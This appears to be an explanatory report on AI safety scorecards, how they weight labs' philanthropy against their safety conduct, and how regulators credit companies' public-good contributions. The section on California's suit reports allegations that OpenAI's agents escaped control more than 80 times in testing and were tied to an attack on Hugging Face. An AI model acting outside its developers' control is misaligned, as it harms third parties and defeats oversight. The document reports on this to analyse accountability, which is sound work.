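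Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators reflect the institute's own activities. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which does give outsiders more information. The other is whether the company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, an open letter organised by the institute that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. Signing the letter instead expresses a political position, and a company can reject a ban and still test its models carefully.

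Neither indicator can have affected the total much, since with equal weights each would make up 1/60 of it. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader to sign the statement, but Z.ai still got a D for Information Sharing.

A more important concern is that the institute's views could affect the whole ranking through the Existential Safety domain, where the reviewers' fears about future systems have the most influence. Without that domain, Anthropic scores 2.80, OpenAI 2.26, Google DeepMind 2.14 and Meta 1.26, which is the same order. Readers who think these fears are exaggerated can therefore still use the ranking of the top four, though they may want to ignore the harshest remarks. They can also read all the evidence the reviewers were given, which the institute publishes.

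The institute can't check most of what companies report about themselves and has to assume it is true, which weakens the evidence for every company.

### Three other scorecards

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025) gives contributions more weight than the AI Safety Index does. It scores seven companies in seven categories, and "boosting safety research" makes up 14% of the total. This category covers mentoring and model access for outsiders, as well as the safety research that companies publish themselves. The AI Safety Index has a separate indicator for published research, so the 14% should be compared with two of the Index's 24 indicators, or about 8%.

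The stated weight understates how much the category matters, because most companies do better in it than in the others:

| Company | Mark for boosting safety research | Points this adds to the total | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 68% | 9.5 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 56% | 7.8 | 21% |
| OpenAI | 37% | 5.2 | 17% |
| Meta | 28% | 3.9 | 5% |

More than three-quarters of Meta's score comes from this one category. Without it, the top three would stay in the same order, but Meta would have almost no points. An assessor should check any weighted score for this kind of reliance on one category by calculating how many points each item actually contributed.

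Stein-Perlman's website describes the marks and weights as "largely judgment calls", and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he wrote that he mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. It doesn't cover anything the labs have done since he last updated it on 15 September 2025.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure. In its latest edition, from December 2025, researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40. This drop may overstate how much more secretive the companies became, because the team also made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Two of these four, xAI and Midjourney,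 got 14 out of 100. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

A company could score high on transparency and still behave badly, for example by fully disclosing a dangerous practice. But poor disclosure makes it harder to check what a company's contributions achieved. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* found that the 13 companies it covers share little or no information about the environmental or societal impact of their models.

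SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied its method to 12 frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a score of 0% on a criterion means the framework doesn't mention it, and 100% means exemplary practice. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

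SaferAI's ratings have no category for philanthropy or support for outside research. In 2025 its founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google had scored fairly low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. It is sensible to judge a framework by its commitments, but it would be unfair to judge Google's whole safety record by that score.

| Scorecard | Last updated | Where contributions count |
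|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | One indicator of 37, about 4% with equal weights |
| AI Lab Watch | September 2025 | One category, 14%, including the companies' own research |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | December 2025 | No separate category, because it measures disclosure |
| SaferAI | July 2026 | No separate category, because it measures safety frameworks |

Anthropic came top in the AI Safety Index, AI Lab Watch and SaferAI's 2025 ratings, but these are not three independent results. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, took its Safety Frameworks indicators and some of the evidence for them from SaferAI. The Index's list of published safety research also builds on one by Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch.

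### Why ratings of the same company disagree

Investors have had this problem for longer, because rating agencies often disagree about how responsible a company is. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The researchers then divided the disagreement into three parts:

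| Source of disagreement | Share | Similar case among AI scorecards |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: judging the same thing differently | 56% | Whether open weights count as support for researchers |
| Scope: including different things | 38% | The AI Safety Index includes military use, and AI Lab Watch has no category for it |
| Weight: giving the same things different importance | 6% | 14% or 8% for safety research and support for outsiders |

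The percentages come from ratings of ordinary listed companies and may differ for AI labs. But they suggest that an assessor should spend less time adjusting weights and more time defining what earns each mark.

Berg and his colleagues also found something like a halo effect. When an agency thought well of a company overall, it tended to give it better marks in individual categories. A generous lab could benefit from this even on a scorecard with no category for giving, because the person marking its safeguards would know about its grants. To reduce this risk, an assessor can have one person mark contributions and another mark conduct, without either seeing the other's marks.

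### One invented lab under three designs

Suppose an assessor uses the same grade point scale to mark an invented lab that gives generously but rushes its testing:

| Item | Mark |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | 1.0 |
| Safeguards in the product | 2.0 |
| Response to incidents | 2.0 |
| Transparency | 3.0 |
| Lobbying | 2.0 |
| Public-good contributions | 4.0 |

The lab's total, the arithmetic mean of all six marks, is 2.33, a C+. Without the contributions it would be 2.0, a C. If the lab stopped testing, its total would fall only to 2.17, still above the 2.0 of a lab with a C for everything, including testing.

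A geometric mean would give the lab 2.14, compared with 1.89 for its conduct alone, so the contributions would still raise its score. The assessor could reduce their weight to 1/24, as in the AI Safety Index. The total would then be 2.08, but the mark for contributions would hardly be worth the work of collecting it.

Readers understand a single total at once and can use it to compare labs and years. That matters if the aim is to put pressure on companies, because a newspaper will print a ranking more readily than a table. A total is reasonable when all the items measure roughly the same thing, such as different kinds of testing, but contributions and conduct are too different for that.

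The assessor could require at least a C− (1.7) on every item of conduct before calculating a total. The hypothetical lab fails on testing, so it gets no total, however much it contributes to the public good. If it raises its testing grade to 2.0, it passes with a total of 2.5.

In April 2025, B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies companies as "B Corps", replaced its points total with minimum requirements in each of seven areas, including human rights, fair work and climate action. Companies had previously needed 80 points out of 200, which they could collect in almost any combination. Critics objected when Nespresso, Nestlé's coffee brand, won certification in 2022 despite complaints about working conditions on farms that supplied it. The new requirements depend on a company's size and sector, and become stricter over five years.

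Thresholds have drawbacks too. A lab that scores 1.6 fails and one that scores 1.7 passes, although the assessor probably can't measure a difference that small. Errors also accumulate when a lab must pass every item. Suppose a lab deserves to pass all five conduct items, and the assessor has a 90% chance of judging each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the lab will pass overall only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Labs should therefore have a right to appeal.

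The threshold's level is also hard to choose. None of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index has a C− or better in all six domains, and only three have at least a D− in all six. If every company fails, the threshold gives them little reason to compete. Raising the requirements over several years, as B Lab does, is a good solution as long as the assessor publishes the dates in advance.

The assessor could report conduct and contributions in separate columns, giving the lab 2.0 for conduct and 4.0 for contributions, and never combine them. In the contributions column, a list of the money disbursed, the estimated number of researchers added and the datasets released would be more informative than a grade.

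This design produces no overall ranking, and some readers will average the two columns themselves. The lab will probably advertise its 4.0 and leave out the 2.0. The assessor can make that harder by always printing the columns together, with the lowest conduct mark beside them. The choice of column for each activity also matters more under this design, especially for safety research that the lab uses in its own products.

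| Design | Result for the invented lab | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One total | 2.33 | Grants can hide poor testing |
| A threshold, then a score | No score, because testing is below 1.7 | Small errors near the line decide the result |
| Two columns | Conduct 2.0 (lowest mark 1.0 for testing), contributions 4.0 | No overall ranking |

Two columns are best for an assessor who wants to report both giving and conduct, and thresholds can still apply within the conduct column. A contribution that qualifies as a valid offset should reduce the particular harm it addresses in the conduct column and should not also count in the contributions column.

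The Future of Life Institute could move support for outside research into its own column and grade Existential Safety on the remaining three indicators without collecting new evidence. Open-weight releases would then be easier to judge. When Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private, after years of releasing its Llama models, outside researchers lost access and the model's safeguards became harder to remove. Those two effects partly cancel out in a single total, but readers could see both in separate columns.

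## What regulators may count in a company's favour

An independent assessor can decide how to combine a company's public-good contributions with its conduct, but officials have to follow a statute or a published policy. They might consider the contributions when they set a penalty, negotiate a settlement, rate the company or decide whether to approve something it wants to do. Under the law, a company can get some credit in each of these cases, mostly for conduct connected to the violation or to the business under review.

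### Criminal sentences

Federal judges in the United States start from sentencing guidelines, which have been advisory since 2005. Until November 2025, the guidelines classed charitable and public service as "not ordinarily relevant" to a departure, which is a sentence outside the recommended range for a reason the guidelines recognised. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) confirms that the commission eliminated departures that month. The old provisions remain only in an appendix, according to the commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 1* (2025).

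Judges now calculate the guideline range and then turn to the factors in the sentencing statute, which include the defendant's "history and characteristics". They can consider good works under that factor, but the statute doesn't set how much weight to give them. Judges also did this before the change. In 2012 Judge Jed Rakoff sentenced Rajat Gupta, a former head of the consultancy McKinsey, to two years for insider trading. The guidelines recommended at least six and a half years, and Rakoff went lower partly because of Gupta's long record of charitable work. A lab founder convicted of a crime could ask for leniency on the same grounds.

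A convicted company has much less room for it. Chapter Eight of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) covers organisations, and for many crimes it provides a formula:

fine range = base fine × minimum and maximum multipliers

The base fine is the largest of a listed figure for the offence, the company's gain, and the loss it knowingly or recklessly caused. The multipliers depend on a culpability score that starts at 5. The score rises if, for example, senior managers took part or the company obstructed the investigation. The table shows what lowers the score, using an invented base fine of $10 million and assuming that nothing raises the score.

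| What the company did | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns credit | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Gave $1 billion to unrelated charities | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Accepted responsibility | 4 | $8 million to $16 million |
| Cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | 3 | $6 million to $12 million |
| Had an effective compliance programme | 2 | $4 million to $8 million |
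| Reported itself promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

Self-reporting combined with cooperation cuts the maximum fine by 90%, but companies seldom earn that credit. In fiscal 2025, judges applied the formula to 36 organisations. According to U.S. Sentencing Commission data, 15 of them cooperated, but none received the credit for self-reporting, and 35 had no compliance programme.

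Judges can also order a company to perform community service, but only to repair harm from the offence. Under the commentary, they should not make a company endow a university chair or give to a local charity unless the gift would help to prevent or correct the offence.

Most complaints against AI labs are civil, so Chapter Eight wouldn't apply to them. It is still a useful model because it rewards what a company did about its own violation.

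### Fines under the AI laws

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for fining the makers of general-purpose models and for fining other companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the largest developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Maximum fine | What affects the amount |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Article 101) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nature, gravity and duration of the violation, proportionality, and commitments the company made to the European Commission or under a code of practice |
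| EU AI Act, other violations (Article 99) | For most large companies, up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Harm, intent, company size, earlier fines, cooperation, self-reporting, steps to reduce the harm, and other aggravating or mitigating factors |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Severity of the violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Whether the company has broken the law before |

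None of these provisions mentions unrelated public benefit. Article 99 comes closest, with its reference to "any other" mitigating factor. A lab could cite its grants under that heading, but a regulator could easily reject the argument, because the factor has to apply to the circumstances of the case and the examples in the text are profits gained and losses avoided through the violation.

The commitments in Article 101 concern how a company builds and manages its models, so credit for them is credit for core commercial conduct. A lab that signed the EU's code of practice and kept to it could ask for a lower fine, whereas Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, would have a weaker case for one.

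The American maximum fines are so low that a discount would hardly matter. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 too. A lab may save far more in fines by lobbying than it could through any credit for philanthropy.

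Older laws can produce bigger penalties. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. But courts can instead count each misleading statement to the public. Counting that way led to a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a case over pelvic mesh implants.

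The two defendants are the company and the OpenAI Foundation. Under the unfair competition law, a judge setting the penalty considers the seriousness, number and persistence of the violations, and the defendant's assets and net worth. The foundation's stake of about $130 billion is therefore a reason for a larger penalty, even though the foundation intends to give the money away. OpenAI could reply that fining a charity takes money from the people it would have helped. The court could address this by imposing most of the penalty on the company.

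### Paying for a project instead of part of a fine

For decades, a company that had broken US environmental law could get a smaller penalty from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by agreeing to fund a supplemental environmental project, meaning something beneficial that the law didn't require. A factory that had released toxic gas might, for example, buy emergency equipment for the local fire service.

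The EPA's 2015 policy required a project to reduce the chance of similar violations, the damage the violation had contributed to, or the wider risk to the people or environment the violation might have affected. A project near the site was more likely to qualify, and a cash donation to a charity never qualified.

The company also couldn't claim credit for anything that a law, a court order or another settlement already required, or for projects it had promised or started before the agency identified the violation. This additionality test would disqualify most of the gifts that AI labs have already announced.

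The policy then limited the discount. Credit normally could not exceed 80% of the project's cost, although the agency could allow more for some outstanding projects. The company also had to pay a minimum penalty in cash:

minimum penalty = the larger of (economic benefit + 10% of gravity) and (25% of gravity)

Economic benefit is what the company gained by breaking the law, such as the money it saved by not installing a filter. Gravity is the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was.

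Suppose a company saved $200,000 and the gravity part of its penalty is $800,000, so it would settle for $1 million without a project. The formula's two amounts are $280,000 and $200,000, and the minimum is the larger, $280,000.

| Cost of project | Credit at 80% | Cash penalty | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| $500,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1.1 million |
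| $900,000 | $720,000 | $280,000 | $1.18 million |
| $1.2 million | $960,000, of which it can use $720,000 | $280,000 | $1.48 million |

The company always pays more in total with a project than without one, but it might still agree to one because the money does something visible near its plant. To limit the publicity value, the policy required the company to say in any public statement about the project that it came from an enforcement settlement. A lab that had to include that disclosure in every grant announcement would get much less reputation laundering out of its grants.

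The Justice Department stopped using these projects in its settlements in 2020, except where Congress had expressly authorised them (Bricker Graydon, *DOJ ends use of supplemental environmental projects as settlement tools*). The Biden administration brought them back. In February 2025 the department ended them again, objecting to payments to organisations that were "neither victims nor parties to the lawsuits" (quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *DOJ Prohibited Supplemental Environmental Projects (SEPs)*, 2025).

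The EPA followed on 5 December 2025 with an internal memo, which *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026) attributes to Craig Pritzlaff, then the agency's acting head of enforcement. The memo bars the projects from all EPA settlements until the agency issues new guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. States can still use the projects.

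The opponents make a serious constitutional argument. Penalties normally go to the Treasury, and Congress decides how to spend them. An official who lets a company fund a project instead is in effect spending public money without a vote in Congress, and may favour causes the administration likes. Supporters answer that the people living beside the factory suffered the pollution and get nothing from a penalty paid to the Treasury.

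Mitigation avoids part of this dispute. Crowell's *Is There a Role Anymore for Supplemental Environmental Projects* explains that a mitigation project must repair the particular damage as closely as possible and does not reduce the company's penalty.

### How examiners rate banks

American bank regulators give credit for public benefit when they rate a bank. Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act in 1977 to counter redlining, or refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, many of them Black. Under the Act, examiners assess how well a bank serves the communities where it operates, including poorer areas. Regulators then take that record into account when the bank applies to merge or open a branch.

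The rules date from 1995. A federal court blocked a 2023 replacement, and in July 2026 two of the three regulators proposed a revision that would keep the basic structure, according to Covington's *The 2026 OCC FDIC Community Reinvestment Act Proposal* (2026). The third, the Federal Reserve, says in *Community Reinvestment Act 2023 Rulemaking* that it still applies the 1995 rules.

A large bank normally takes three tests:

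| Test | Outstanding | High satisfactory | Low satisfactory | Needs to improve | Substantial noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Investment | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Service | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A total of 20 or more earns an overall rating of "outstanding", 11 to 19 earns "satisfactory", 5 to 10 earns "needs to improve", and anything lower earns "substantial noncompliance". Grants can count under the investment test if they support community development, such as affordable housing, in the right area.

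A bank's total can't exceed three times its lending points. A bank with 3 points for lending and 6 on each of the other tests would have 15, enough for "satisfactory", but the limit reduces its total to 9 and its rating to "needs to improve". Generous grants can raise a bank's rating, but not to "satisfactory" if it lends this badly.

Illegal lending can lower the rating further. Examiners consider evidence that a bank discriminated against borrowers or broke certain consumer protection laws. They also consider how widespread the practice was, what the bank had done to prevent it and whether it has corrected the problem. In 2017 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency cut Wells Fargo's rating by two levels, from "outstanding" to "needs to improve", because of extensive evidence of discriminatory and illegal credit practices.

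The system is also lenient in that well over 90% of banks receive one of the top two ratings, so passing does little to distinguish one bank from another. A bank earns most of the credit toward its rating through its ordinary business of making loans, usually at a profit. Under an equivalent system, an AI lab would earn most of its credit by making its own products safe and useful for people the market neglects, and little for separate fellowships or health grants.

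### What OpenAI offered and what the attorneys general required

Because a charity controlled OpenAI, the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, not to object to its October 2025 restructuring. On the day the restructuring closed, OpenAI's chairman announced the foundation's $25 billion commitment in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), but the two states had negotiated a different set of promises.

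| | The $25 billion commitment | The safety terms |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | Money for health and for technical work on AI resilience | A nonprofit committee can halt a release, and the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Document | OpenAI's announcement | California's signed memorandum and Delaware's statement of no objection |
| Deadline | None | One year to appoint another director who sits only on the nonprofit's board; most other terms applied from the start |
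| If OpenAI doesn't deliver | No agreed remedy | California can take a dispute over its memorandum to court |

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) never mentions the $25 billion, and one clause states that the document contains all the agreed terms. The commitment is also missing from the conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Officials may have welcomed the money privately, but they didn't make it a condition of their consent. They did examine whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price for the rights it gave up, but protecting a charity's assets would have required that whatever the charity planned to fund.

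Under the most important safety term, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before certain major changes, such as a change in who controls the company, and the state can hire experts to review them at the nonprofit's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

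California obtained one benefit unrelated to AI safety. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties, and the preamble praises the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists the headquarters beside safety and the protection of charitable assets. There's no evidence that Bonta traded safety terms for jobs, but a regulator who wants to avoid that suspicion should keep local investment out of a safety agreement.

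Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, defended the result as a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Taylor called it the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. A group of critics, including a former OpenAI employee and Encode's Nathan Calvin, partly agreed. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), they judged the outcome much better than OpenAI's first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company.

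The critics also found several weaknesses. The two boards have nearly the same members, and an unpublished document from September 2024 defines some of the committee's powers. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed when it should be cautious. The critics called the philanthropic plans laudable if OpenAI carries them out well, but feared the foundation would avoid research that exposed costly faults in OpenAI's models.

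Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen rejected the deal outright. In the group's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, he predicted that the foundation would do "some good work" while serving the company's interests, and he wanted the states to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to new charities. That would have removed the conflict of interest, but also the only body with a legal duty to put the mission first.

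OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as another independent director in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. But OpenAI Report Card, a critical website that grades the company's compliance, points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the company's board too.

The California suit is a harder test. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, then obstructed the state's investigation. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports the response of OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, who said that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports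 and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

The court has not ruled on these allegations. But the committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so Bonta can reasonably ask what the committee knew about the tests and whether it tried to stop them. If it had no staff to find out, its power to halt a model was weaker than it appeared. The foundation's grants, however useful, would not be evidence of what the committee knew or did.

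### A rule for AI labs

A legislature that wanted to give labs some credit could adapt the EPA's conditions. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a lab could earn credit by paying for independent security work at the sites its agents had entered. It would get no credit for a literacy course, which has no link to the violation, or for a grant it had announced before the attack. Even after credit, the penalty should at least recover what the lab gained by skipping precautions. Someone independent of the lab should check what the work cost, and free model credits should count at what they cost the lab to provide.

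The sentencing guidelines' discount for self-reporting would be even more valuable. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. A large, predictable reduction in penalties for prompt and complete reports would give labs a reason to disclose all their incidents, and regulators would learn about failures they can't see from outside. A lab that leaves incidents out should lose the reduction.

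The case against giving any credit for funded projects is strong. Rich companies can afford more of them, so the discount favours the labs that need it least. A lab might also postpone a useful grant until it needs something to offer in a settlement. Officials would have to estimate benefits much harder to measure than cleaner air near a factory, and they may already be too lenient with generous companies, as the study of bribery fines suggests. Under the tobacco treaty's guidelines, governments should refuse the industry's contributions, which avoids these problems. The UN Guiding Principles don't let good works offset a failure to respect human rights.

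For AI labs, mitigation is the better model. A regulator could order a lab to repair the damage and pay for security work, and still impose the full penalty. Injured people would get help, and nobody would have to decide how much a research grant should reduce a fine. The main drawback is that a lab has less reason to settle quickly. A discount for early reporting and cooperation would partly restore that incentive.
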